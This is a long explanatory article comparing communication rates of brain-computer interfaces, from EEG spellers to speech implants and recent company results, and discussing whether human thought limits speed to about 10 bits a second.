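For the first nine months, Harrell could use the implant only with a researcher present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. From day 281, his carers could start the system themselves, and his average rose to 9.5 hours. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days. By the end of the study, he had used it for about 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences containing nearly two million words.

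He averaged 56 wpm, which is about the speed of an ordinary typist and at least eight times as fast as he could communicate before. Carers who had learned to understand his speech could relay it at 6.8 wpm, and he typed at 6.3 wpm with a head-controlled mouse.

The 56 wpm average covers only the time he was talking. His two million words average fewer than 9 wpm over all 3,800 hours. He spoke for only about 580 of those hours, and spent the rest listening, reading, using his computer or doing something else while the system was on. A faster decoder would shorten his turns in a conversation but wouldn't affect most of his day.

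On each array, more than 90% of Harrell's electrodes still picked up spikes after 19 months, although one array occasionally had fewer active electrodes while he was speaking. By contrast, Neuralink's first participant lost most of his electrode threads early on. Harrell's daily calibration was short: he read at most 20 sentences from a screen.

Speech alone was not enough to use a computer. Website addresses, for example, are hard to dictate to a decoder designed for English sentences, so the team added an on-screen keyboard that the participant could control with his eyes or a cursor. He moved the cursor by attempting hand movements, which the electrodes in his speech area could also detect.

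This setup allowed a rare comparison of a brain implant and an eye tracker in the same person. On a 6 × 6 grid with large squares, Harrell achieved 2.6 bits a second with the eye tracker and 1.7 with the implant. On a 14 × 14 grid with small squares, he achieved 0.8 with the eye tracker and 2.9 with the implant. In daily life he mostly used the eye tracker for the large buttons of the speech program and the implant for the smaller buttons on his own computer.

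The system is still a research prototype. Wires from the electrodes pass out through his skin, four computers stand on a cart, and a carer takes about 20 minutes each day to set it all up. All the results come from one man, so it is unclear how typical they are.

### How Harrell rated his own sentences

In free conversation, Harrell chose a rating on the screen after each sentence. He was supposed to mark a sentence as correct only if every word was right, so a sentence was wrong if the decoder wrote "cat" when he had said "cats".

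The 92% of sentences that Harrell rated at least mostly correct consists of 53% that the decoder got completely right, 13% that he corrected himself, and 26% that he rated mostly correct. He told the researchers that "mostly" meant at least two thirds of the words were right, which is a lenient standard for a short message. One sentence with this rating read "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

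These figures suggest a word error rate of roughly 6%. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, and 53% of sentences that long would be flawless if each word had an independent chance of about 6% of being wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same sentences, which leaves more of the others flawless. The decoder was therefore less accurate in conversation than in the copying test, where it got 3.5% of silently spoken words wrong.

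A journal reviewer asked whether the team had checked Harrell's ratings. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they knew of no objective way to do so, since they couldn't ask him what he had meant in every flawed sentence. They had told him that the decoder learned from the sentences he marked as correct, so careless ratings would make it worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button less than 1% of the time.

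His habits may also have made the decoder look worse than it was. He believes most of the completely wrong sentences came from repeated attempts to get one exact word. He also often ran several sentences together, which the system counted as one. The longest of these that it decoded correctly had 215 words.

### Company results from autumn 2026

Harrell would like the system to be portable and wireless, and two companies are testing fully implanted devices that could help. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, had used its implant for real-time conversation. The company says she chose her own words, answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The device has 421 fine wires, according to The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival*, and transmits its data through the skin without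 a cable.

The announcement quotes two of her replies, which the device decoded without a mistake. They show that it works outside a copying test, but a few successful sentences are weak evidence of its usual accuracy or speed. She can still speak a little, and her husband often understands her, so people with no speech left might get different results.

On 28 October, Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS reached 75 wpm in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%, or about one word in 17. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) ("New breakthrough at Musk's brain company Neuralink") adds that the trial's lead researcher, Nader Pouratian, presented data at a meeting of ALS specialists.

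The error rate is plausible for such an early stage, since Harrell's decoder had a 9.8% error rate on its second day with a vocabulary of the same size. The speed is harder to judge because Neuralink has not published a full paper or said whether 75 wpm is an average or a peak, or whether the participant was copying sentences or talking freely. The trial began in October 2025 and is to include about six people, mainly to test safety. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 2029 as the deadline for reporting the trial's results.

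The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The last column again assumes that each wrong word costs two extra words.

| Speech implant | Task | Words a minute | Words wrong | Words a minute after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Copying | 62 | 23.8% | 32 |
| UCSF, 2023 | Copying, small vocabulary | 78 | 25% | 39 |
| Harrell, aloud | Copying | 30.6 | under 1% | 30 |
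| Harrell, silent | Copying | 49.7 | 3.5% | 46 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Not stated | 75 | 5.8% | 66 |

By this measure, the 2023 systems were hardly faster than Harrell speaking aloud. Neuralink's participant would be well ahead of everyone else if 75 wpm turns out to be an average. Even then, Neuralink's device might not be better, because a speech decoder can only go as fast as its user attempts to speak, and ALS slows some people's speech much more than others'.

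### Turning brain activity directly into a voice

Harrell also wants a decoder that produces a voice without writing text first. In his current system, the synthetic voice can't start until the sentence is finished, so he can't easily interrupt someone or change his tone halfway through. Text also leaves out pitch, emphasis and sounds such as "hmm".

A brain-to-voice decoder predicts the acoustic features of speech from each short stretch of brain activity and immediately turns them into sound. To train it, researchers need to know what the person's speech should have sounded like. Someone who can't speak clearly can't record that speech, so researchers generate it artificially from the text the person was trying to say and line it up with the brain signals.

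Harrell has tried this in experiments described in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar and colleagues, 2025). His synthetic voice had a delay of about a fortieth of a second, and he could stress particular words, turn a statement into a question and sing simple melodies. Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without the implant.

That is a large improvement for him, but his text decoder gets more than 95% of words right. The voice decoder is less accurate because it plays each sound right away, whereas the text decoder can wait for the rest of the sentence before choosing a word. The voice decoder also works without a dictionary, so it can't correct a slightly wrong sound to fit a real word. Better recordings could reduce the errors, and systems that wait a little longer may be a good compromise. *A woman who hadn't spoken an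 intelligible word in twenty years* (Moran, 2026) describes an implant that gives a stroke survivor a synthetic voice almost in real time.

An immediate voice would mainly shorten the pauses between speakers. It would not in itself raise words per minute, since the user would still have to attempt every word. It would also remove a safeguard, because Harrell can currently read a sentence before deciding whether to have it spoken.

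### Inner speech

Silent speech was faster and took less effort for Harrell, but it was less accurate. Inner speech takes even less effort because the user only imagines the words and doesn't try to move. This could help people who tire quickly or whose breathing and facial muscles limit how fast they can attempt to talk.

Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested inner speech with four implant users in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. Imagined words produced patterns in the motor cortex that resembled those of attempted speech but were weaker. The researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy. This is about as accurate as the 2023 decoders were for attempted speech, and far better than anything researchers have achieved from outside the skull. The result doesn't yet show that inner speech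 is faster in practice, because correcting errors would take up much of any time saved.

The company Paradromics has since reported finding distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. In September 2026, Neuralink released a video of a man with ALS, the third participant in its speech trial. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes him as communicating by thinking words. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) also calls it imagined speech but notes that peer-reviewed data are still missing. It is hard to tell from a video whether someone is imagining speech or silently attempting to talk.

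If inner speech resembles attempted speech in the brain, a decoder might pick up words the user never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues found some evidence of this. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder could detect traces of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. Detecting these traces is still far from decoding someone's free-flowing thoughts.

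The same study tested two protections. For people who use attempted speech, the researchers trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which is possible because attempted and inner speech differ in a part of the neural signal that reflects the intention to move. For people who use inner speech, they added a password that the user has to imagine before decoding starts. The password, "chitty chitty bang bang", rarely comes up by accident, and the system recognised it more than 98% of the time.

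Stored recordings raise a separate privacy problem. Harrell's system normally saves his brain signals and sentences, which the researchers use to train later decoders. Since day 462 he has been able to switch on a privacy mode in which the decoder works as usual but saves nothing. He can also switch off speech detection.

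## All the channels on one scale

An EEG speller's information transfer rate (ITR) can be compared with an implant's text bits by calculating both measures for both devices. This comparison uses the flicker speller from the earlier worked example (40 targets, 90% accuracy, 60 selections a minute) and the handwriting implant (31 characters, 94.1% accuracy, 90 characters a minute).

Each of the speller's selections carries 4.32 bits by the ITR formula, so at one selection a second the speller reaches 4.3 bits a second. A perfect choice among the implant's 31 characters would carry 4.95 bits. The formula's two error terms, −0.08 and −0.53, reduce this to 4.34 bits, so at 1.5 characters a second the implant reaches 6.5 bits a second.

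For text, *World's fastest brain-computer interface* accounts for corrections by multiplying the selections per minute by 2P − 1, where P is the accuracy. This gives 60 × 0.8 = 48 characters a minute for the speller and 90 × 0.882 = 79 for the implant. At 1 bit per character, those rates are 0.8 and 1.3 bits of text a second.

| Measure, in bits a second | Flicker speller | Handwriting implant |
|---|---|---|
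| ITR | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Text bits, errors left in | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Text bits, errors corrected | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The implant is 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the speller in every row. The speller looks faster only if you compare its 4.3 with the implant's 1.5, which is from a different row.

The EEG record of 7.9 bits a second beats the implant's ITR too. Ming and colleagues' ten volunteers averaged 83 selections a minute, and 92% were right. If every selection had been a letter, they would have produced about 69 characters of corrected text a minute, fewer than the implant's 79. Their ITR was still higher because they chose among at least 80 targets, so each correct selection counted for more bits.

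### When more targets help

A speller with 200 targets needs 62 error-free selections a minute to reach the record ITR of 473 bits a minute, while one with 40 targets needs 89. If each selection produces one letter, the 40-target speller types 44% faster at the same ITR.

Ming and colleagues' offline results show that choosing a design by its ITR can make typing slower. With 0.7 seconds per selection, going from 40 to 80 targets raised the average ITR by 9%, from 432 to 471 bits a minute, but lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 92.6%. For someone typing letters, the extra errors would have cut the speed after corrections by 11%, from about 82 characters a minute to 73.

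Extra targets do help when they save selections. A key for "the" and the space after it replaces four selections with one. Chinese is an even better example because a writer needs roughly 3,000 characters. On a 40-key screen, two selections can distinguish only 1,600 characters, so each character takes three selections. On an 80-key screen, two selections can distinguish 6,400, so two are enough. At Ming and colleagues' pace, and ignoring errors, going from three selections to two would raise the speed from 29 to 43 Chinese characters a minute.

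The number of targets in a speller is sometimes unclear. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces* discusses a speller with five flickering commands, four to move a cursor and one to confirm the letter under it. This speller could have 5 targets, counting commands, or 32, counting characters. A letter that took four commands would count as 9.3 bits by the first method and 5 by the second. *ChatBCI* (2024) describes a P300 speller whose targets are also hard to count, because suggestions from a language model change the keyboard, so it gives two ITRs, one of them a lower bound.

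### Objections to the ITR and proposed replacements

*Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) recalculated the results of 11 earlier studies to measure how much the formula's assumptions matter. One P300 speller had an ITR of 19.9 bits a minute. This fell to 15.9 after accounting for some letters being more common than others, and to 9.4 after also accounting for the two preceding letters.

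Assuming that errors fall evenly on all wrong targets instead makes the estimate too low. In spellers that flash rows and columns, about 41% of errors land on a neighbour of the intended letter and another 45% elsewhere in its row or column, so a wrong letter still helps narrow down the intended one. Accounting for this made little difference for the speller above, which was right 92% of the time, but it raised the estimate from 12.9 to 18.1 bits a minute for another that was right only 54% of the time. Arslan and Sinha found that uneven errors also matter in flicker spellers, where they affected the rate more than changing how often each target was used.

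A typist who makes mistakes can even have a higher ITR than one who makes none. Suppose someone with a 36-key speller types ten characters in ten minutes without an error. The ITR is 5.2 bits a minute. Another person types the same text but makes five errors and corrects them all, which takes 20 selections, 15 of them right. If this person also finishes in ten minutes, the ITR is 6.2 bits a minute. Even if they take eleven minutes, it is 5.6, still higher than the first typist's. Speier and colleagues explain that the extra selections raise the score by more than the lower accuracy reduces it.

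Ignoring pauses can change the score even more, turning Ming and colleagues' live average of 7.9 bits a second into 25.7.

Speier and colleagues propose replacing the ITR with a measure that includes letter frequencies, context and typical errors. The choice of measure can change a speller's design. They reanalysed a P300 speller that keeps flashing until it is confident enough in a letter. The required confidence was 86% when the speller was tuned for the highest ITR and 49% when it was tuned for their own measure. The lower threshold makes sense if readers can work out garbled words, but it would be a bad choice for a password or for a user who wants to correct every mistake.

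Other replacements account for corrections directly. Bekhelifi and Mebtouche mention several, including the average time needed to type a character successfully. These measures are easier to interpret than the ITR, but they depend on the keyboard and its software, so they are less informative about the brain signal.

Speech decoders have a different problem, because users may want to say words outside the decoder's vocabulary. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, therefore multiply the information a decoder conveys about words in its vocabulary by the share of the user's intended words that the vocabulary covers. If a user may want any of 1,000 equally likely words, a decoder that perfectly decodes a 50-word vocabulary conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the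 time conveys 3.98 bits.

On this scale, Harrell's speech implant conveyed 93.7% of the information in the words of ordinary spoken English in 2024, and Stanford's 2023 implant conveyed 72%. The best MEG decoder of heard speech reached 2.4%. With a 50-word vocabulary, the Stanford implant conveyed 6.4% for ordinary English but 40% for a set of words chosen for people who need communication aids, so a small vocabulary can be useful if it contains the right words.

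These percentages measure information per word, not speed. Multiplying them by words per minute puts the Stanford implant ahead, at the equivalent of 45 perfectly decoded words a minute against Harrell's 30. But like the ITR, this measure doesn't account for corrections, which would eliminate nearly all of that lead. It also ignores the context of each word, so its bits are not text bits.

### A comparison that mixes units

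Hua (2026) argues in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* that AI will end the keyboard's role as the default tool of office work. Hua gives a rate of 50 to 100 bits a second for electrodes in or on the brain and about 1 bit a second for recordings from outside the skull, which suggests a gap of 50 to 100 times.

None of the results from people with implants that Hua lists in the same passage comes close to 50 to 100 bits a second. Hua puts the handwriting implant at 90 characters a minute, a speech implant at 78 wpm and Neuralink's cursor at 8 bits a second. At 1 bit per character, that range would be 600 to 1,200 wpm, about four to seven times the speed of comfortable speech. Even at 5 bits per character, it would be 120 to 240 wpm. Hua's figure for recordings from outside the skull is a reasonable text speed for a good flicker speller, but it is far below the record if Hua means the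 ITR.

Hua also credits Paradromics' implant with more than 200 bits a second. This figure comes from *SONIC*, a benchmark in which a decoder identifies tones from brain activity, which Paradromics ran on sheep with implants in the auditory cortex. It measures the device's capacity rather than how fast a user can send messages. The company says the result cannot be expected to carry over directly to other applications.

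### The comparison

The table below uses the same conversion for every channel. Text bits are words per minute divided by twelve, without deducting any remaining errors. The ITR column treats keyboard typing and handwriting as free choices among 31 characters. For the typing implant, it assumes 30 keys and the neural network's own error rate of about 10%. The starred figures are achieved bit rates from grid tests, with errors already deducted.

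| Channel | Words a minute | Text bits a second | ITR, bits a second | Errors | Setting | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, P300 or imagined movement | 0.2–1 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.07–0.5 | Varies | Laboratory, typical | Many studies |
| EEG, flicker, record | No text | – | 7.9 | 8% of selections | Laboratory, cued, average | 10 |
| EEG, flicker, free spelling | 9.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 5% of selections | Laboratory, set phrase, average | 8 |
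| Cursor implant, 2017 | 7.8 | 0.65 | 3.7* | Deducted | Copying, short tests, average | Best of 3 |
| Cursor implant, Neuralink 2026 | No text | – | 11.3* | Deducted | Company test, peak | 1 |
| Handwriting implant | 18 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.9% of characters | Copying, average | 1 |
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 | About 7 | 1.6% of words | Copying, peak | Faster of 2 |
| Speech implant, Harrell | 56 | 4.7 | – | At least 6% of words (estimate) | Home, free conversation, average | 1 |
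| Speech implant, Neuralink 2026 | 75 | 6.3 | – | 5.8% of words | Not stated | 1 |
| Phone typing | 36 | 3.0 | 14 | 2.3% of characters | Online test, copying, average | 37,370 |
| Desktop typing | 52 | 4.3 | 21 | 1% of characters | Online test, copying, average | 168,960 |
| Desktop typing, expert | 120 | 10 | 50 | – | Benchmark | – |
| Speech | 160 | 13 | – | – | Comfortable narration | – |

Willett and colleagues are the source for the first row's text speed of 1 to 5 characters a minute.

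The handwriting implant produces about twice as many words per minute as free spelling with a flicker speller, and the typing implant produces 2.4 times as many. The average phone user is four times as fast as the flicker speller, and the average desktop typist is nearly six times as fast. Harrell's speech implant is six times as fast, and comfortable speech is 17 times as fast. The best user of the 2017 cursor implant typed no faster than the flicker speller allows.

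Among the implants, only those for speech reach ordinary typing speeds. With his speech implant, Harrell talks slightly faster than the average desktop typist types, though correcting his errors would erase that advantage. His speed is about a third of normal speaking speed. According to Smithsonian magazine, phone users the same age as the typing implant's faster user type about 27 wpm, which explains Nature Asia's figure of 81%.

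Measured by ITR, the EEG record is a little over half the speed of an average phone typist. Comparing the record's ITR of 7.9 bits with the phone typist's 3.0 text bits would wrongly suggest that an EEG cap is more than twice as fast as a phone.

The twofold gap between EEG and handwriting implants could easily change with more participants. The EEG figure is an average of eight healthy volunteers, while the implant figure comes from one paralysed man who had earlier been the best of three participants at controlling a cursor. Differences between users can be just as large. One user of the typing implant reached 110 characters a minute and the other reached 47, with 81% accuracy according to Smithsonian magazine. The gap between the flicker speller and a desktop keyboard is much less likely to change, since even the slowest tenth of desktop typists averaged 20.9 wpm.

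### What a rate leaves out

Words per minute leave out delays, such as the nearly two seconds Harrell usually waits for the final version of a sentence. They also leave out calibration time. In Willett and colleagues' handwriting study, each day began with 50 practice sentences. Later analysis showed that 30 would have given the same accuracy, while 10 would have raised the character error rate from 5.9% to 8.5%. Ten sentences took 8.7 minutes, so 30 would take about 26. Someone who then wrote for an hour at 90 characters a minute would average 63 over the whole session. The researchers also simulated a decoder that retrains itself on its own corrected output. With sessions no more than a week apart, it got 7.3% of characters wrong without any practice sentences.

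A fast device is of little use if people can't tolerate it for long. Neuralink reported that its first three participants used their implants for an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month, according to The Debrief. Willett and colleagues note that flicker spellers occupy the eyes, usually set the pace and need a panel of flashing lights. Cursor users can look around and choose their own pace, which may matter more than a small difference in typing speed. *Comprehensive evaluation methods for translating BCI into practical applications* recommends measuring mental workload alongside the ITR, because users may find even a fast system unacceptable if it is too demanding.

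The EEG spellers need no operation. Paradromics' device requires wires in the brain and a transceiver in the chest, and some of an implant's electrodes may not work after surgery. Popular Science reported that 39% of electrodes worked after the second human Neuralink implant. Whether the extra speed is worth an operation depends on what else the person can use. Someone with good control of their eyes can use a flicker speller or an eye tracker. Someone who can't hold their gaze steady may be left with a P300 speller at 1 to 5 characters a minute. If the handwriting implant worked as well for that person as it did for T5, it would be at least 18 times as fast.

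## Is the limit in the device or in the person?

Comfortable speech carries about 13 text bits a second, nearly three times as much as Harrell's implant delivers. Better electrodes and decoders may close that gap. Whether they could make communication much faster than ordinary speech depends on how fast people can decide what to send. In a December 2024 review in *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister argue that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits a second, whatever the task.

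### The case for 10 bits a second

The rates for expert typing and speech don't prove that thinking is slow, because the limit might be in the fingers and mouth. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to move fast. Their main example is a contest in which the competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. In 2023, Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Over 5.5 seconds, that is 11.8 bits a second.

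Cherry solved the cube in 7.3 seconds, or 8.9 bits a second by the same count, which is only slightly slower than he took it in. If his hands had been the bottleneck, the difference should have been much larger. A machine that read his mind and turned the cube instantly would have saved him those 7.3 seconds, but he would still have needed 5.5 seconds to take in the cube.

Cherry also had to remember the cube's arrangement, so memorising it, rather than seeing it, may have been the slow step. Zheng and Meister respond with results from memory contests, where people have to retain information for longer.

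| Task | Bits taken in | Seconds | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a scrambled cube | 65 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 | 12.74 | 17.7 |
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |

The card contestants had to recall the deck five minutes after first seeing it, yet the record holder took in information faster than Cherry did. So having to remember information for longer doesn't seem to slow people down much. But all three tasks involve memorising, so none of them measures perception alone.

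Laboratory choice tasks need much less memory. In a 1952 experiment, one of two to ten lamps lit up and people pressed the matching key. Later work found that reaction time grows by about a fifth of a second for each extra bit of choice, or about 5 bits a second.

The video games on Zheng and Meister's list are weaker evidence. The paper's estimate for professional StarCraft players is about 10 bits a second, rising to 16.7 when they perform 1,000 actions a minute at the height of battle. This assumes that each action carries 1 bit, like a letter of English, so the estimate mostly measures how fast the players press keys. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 equally likely placements for each piece and three to four pieces a second. Those assumptions give 16 to 21 bits a second, but their table lists 7.

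The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. A light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can signal about 100 distinguishable voltage levels and change about 20 times a second. The Shannon-Hartley formula gives it a capacity of 20 × log2(100²), or roughly 270 bits a second. Six million cones give 1.6 billion bits a second for one eye, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The eye would reach this maximum only if every cone received its own rapidly changing light. Real scenes are more predictable, so the actual ratio must be smaller, though still enormous.

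### One thing at a time

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The visual cortex analyses thousands of small patches of a scene at once. But when people respond to two things in quick succession, the second response is delayed. At a party they can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

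An interface's extra channels would go unused unless the person could compose several messages at once.

Nobody knows what in the brain imposes this limit. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains evolved to steer an animal that can be in only one place at a time, and that human thought inherited the same design. They also point out that a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, so a shortage of neurons is an unlikely explanation. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the review, says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He may be right, but it is hard to tell how fixed the limit is without knowing its mechanism.

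### What the count leaves out

The bit-rate count also leaves out unconscious control of the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits a second. He considers 14 major groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, recorded ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10.

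This calculation assumes every joint can jump to any position at any moment. But the position of a walker's knee is about as predictable from the previous step as a "u" is after a "q", so the true figure is lower, though Sauerbrei is probably right that it is well above 10.

But people can't use most of this activity to send messages, because they don't choose the individual adjustments. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains how a few decisions can produce complicated behaviour. A practised cube solver decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. The rest of the behaviour comes from trained movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. Sauerbrei, too, called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

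A related objection is that the count includes only the output that is scored in a task. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* gives the example of a pianist who reads the music, listens, works the pedals and shapes the phrasing all at once. A count of correct notes would miss the timing and loudness, which the pianist chooses deliberately, although much of the playing is practised movement and the sheet music dictates the notes.

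Zheng and Meister have good reason to score only the task. Without a task, the number of bits depends on how finely someone measures the movement. Measuring a toe scratch in microns instead of centimetres would raise the count, even though the movement would be the same.

Still, the choice of task affects the result. A transcript leaves out tone and emphasis, which speakers often use on purpose, so speech must convey somewhat more than 13 bits of intended information a second. An implant that decoded a user's tone as well as their words could exceed that rate without the user thinking any faster.

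Angle accepts that people make decisions slowly but argues that they want more from an implant than a way to transmit decisions. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires only one bit, so a paralysed player could score by telling a robot "left", but would miss the aiming and throwing, which are most of the fun. This is a good argument for high-capacity implants that control limbs or restore sight, but it doesn't show that people could write or talk faster. Angle's company also has a commercial interest in the argument.

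### Rates well above 10

Zheng and Meister's own table gives rates far above 10 bits a second for reading (28 to 45), speech (39) and recognising objects (30 to 50).

The speech figure is high because it was calculated without most of the context that makes words predictable. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) also gives separate rates of about 39 bits a second for speech sounds and about 13 for words.

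The figure for objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second come to 40 bits a second. But this counts only the time the drawings were visible. Viewers may have kept identifying them after they disappeared, and naming them took more time. If the whole process took two seconds, the rate would be 10 bits a second. "Theoretical" rates for EEG spellers also leave out part of the time the task takes.

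Reading is harder to explain away, since even a modest silent reading speed of 252 wpm amounts to 21 text bits a second. But readers don't have to choose the words and can skim the predictable ones, so reading speed may be a poor guide to how fast people can compose a message. Researchers who accept a bottleneck also disagree about its size. *Vision* (2025) puts the limit for visual recognition at about 40 bits a second.

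Zheng and Meister reply that a factor of a few hardly matters when the gap they want to explain is a factor of 100 million. That is fair for their purposes, but for interfaces the difference matters a lot. If the ceiling is 10 bits a second, expert typists have already reached it, but if it is 40, an interface could in principle be three times as fast as comfortable speech.

### Could there be a faster stream of thought?

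All these measurements come from people using their eyes, hands or voices. Jiang points out that they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that people never express.

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that the fingers and larynx "are not a tight bottleneck", because perception runs at about the same rate. But how fast people take in a Rubik's cube is only indirect evidence of how fast they can think of something to say. Zheng and Meister's closest example of that is the game Twenty Questions, where a player who thinks of one of a million things within a few seconds has produced 20 bits, at 10 bits a second or less. This is a rough estimate, since nobody timed the thought itself.

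Ordinary speech provides better evidence. People can move their mouths faster than they do when they talk freely, so choosing what to say probably limits their speed. They are therefore unlikely to have many finished sentences waiting to be spoken. They may have thoughts they haven't yet put into words, but a decoder would have to supply the words.

The average typist types 52 wpm, but people talk at about 160 wpm, so most typists can think of words faster than they can type them. Zheng and Meister's typing comparison works only because they chose an expert typist.

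Jiang also offers an evolutionary argument against a much faster inner stream. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but have rhythms of similar frequency, possibly because muscles work at similar speeds in all of them. A brain that evolved to control a body would have had little use for plans that ran far ahead of it. The argument is suggestive, but the frequency of a brain rhythm doesn't determine how much information the brain processes in each cycle.

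### What the sheep experiment measured

Implants can distinguish brain states much faster than 10 bits a second. Paradromics developed its SONIC benchmark to measure this capacity before testing implants in people. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues describe results from two sheep with electrodes in the auditory cortex, which processes sound.

Nine to ten months after implantation, the researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones to two sheep. A neural network predicted each tone from the activity at 421 electrodes between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The mutual information between the tones played and the network's predictions averaged 202 bits a second in one sheep and 230 in the other.

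Recording and processing added 56 milliseconds of delay, 45 of which came from waiting for enough brain activity to identify the tone. *SONIC* reports that a shorter wait cut the total delay to 11 milliseconds, with the rate still above 100 bits a second.

All the information in the sheep experiment came from the computer that chose the tones. With 14 different tones lasting 10 milliseconds each, the computer could send up to 381 bits a second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes a demonstration in which the company sent text this way. It represented each letter by a sequence of five tones, played the tones to a sheep and recovered the letters from the animal's brain activity. The sheep didn't choose the letters, just as the volunteers whose responses gave an estimated EEG capacity of 63 bits a second didn't choose the random flicker they were shown.

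Paradromics says its rate is 10 to 20 times higher than the rates in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials. But participants in those trials had to decide what to select and then control a cursor, so Paradromics is comparing its device's capacity with the rates that people achieved.

Still, the experiment shows that an implant can extract far more than 13 bits a second from at least one part of the cortex. The result may not hold for the motor cortex, where speech implants record activity that the user has to generate. When the company left out randomly chosen electrodes, the rate fell. It had not levelled off with all of them included, so more electrodes would probably increase it further.

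A slow user can also benefit from a fast device. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution image to read a licence plate even though the plate number takes only a few bytes. Similarly, a speech decoder may need detailed recordings to identify each word reliably. Spare capacity can also reduce delays and errors.

### What the user is willing to send

Jiang distinguishes three levels of bandwidth. Interface capacity is how much neural activity a device can record, which depends on things like the number of electrodes. Decodable states are the brain states that software can tell apart in those recordings. Confirmed expression is what the user recognises and accepts as their own message.

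A decoder may detect a word the user considered and rejected, or a movement the user prepared and then cancelled. In a mild case of this, the decoder in Kunz and colleagues' inner-speech experiment picked up traces of numbers that participants were silently counting. Detecting more such states would increase the amount of decoded information without increasing the amount the person meant to communicate.

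Jiang predicts diminishing returns from improving the device. Early improvements can be large because an implant bypasses damaged nerves and better recordings reduce errors. As the device gets faster, a larger share of the time goes into forming and confirming messages, which extra electrodes don't speed up.

Jiang gives no figures for this, but if a user silently reads each ten-word sentence at 252 wpm before sending it, the reading takes about 2.4 seconds.

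| Decoder speed, wpm | Seconds to decode | Seconds to check | Resulting speed, wpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 46 |
| 160 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 98 |
| 1,600 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 218 |

Raising the decoder's speed from Harrell's to that of comfortable speech more than doubles the output. A further tenfold increase only doubles it again, and no decoder could raise it above 252 wpm. The last row is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the user can compose sentences at 1,600 wpm.

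Users of a very reliable decoder might not need to check all of its output, just as healthy speakers don't review each sentence before saying it. They would then be limited only by how fast they could form the message. Prediction software could offer whole sentences for approval, but some of the wording would then come from the software, as with other language models.

### Where the limit lies today

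P300 spellers and interfaces based on imagined movement are limited by the device. Healthy users can talk at about 13 text bits a second but send less than 0.1 through the EEG. Systems that decode typing from EEG are also limited by the device, since the volunteers type normally but the recordings lose most of what they type.

The eyes are part of what limits the speed of flicker spellers, but only because the interface requires people to look at one key after another.

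Current implants also convey messages much more slowly than people can compose them. Sometimes the limit is in the person rather than the hardware. Lack of practice slowed T18 at first, and ALS probably limits how fast Harrell can attempt to speak. Neither case is evidence of a general limit on how fast people can think.

A limit in the person would probably begin to matter near the speed of natural speech, about 13 text bits a second. People might go somewhat faster if they didn't have to move their mouths, but nobody has yet built an interface fast enough to find out how much.

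### How to find out

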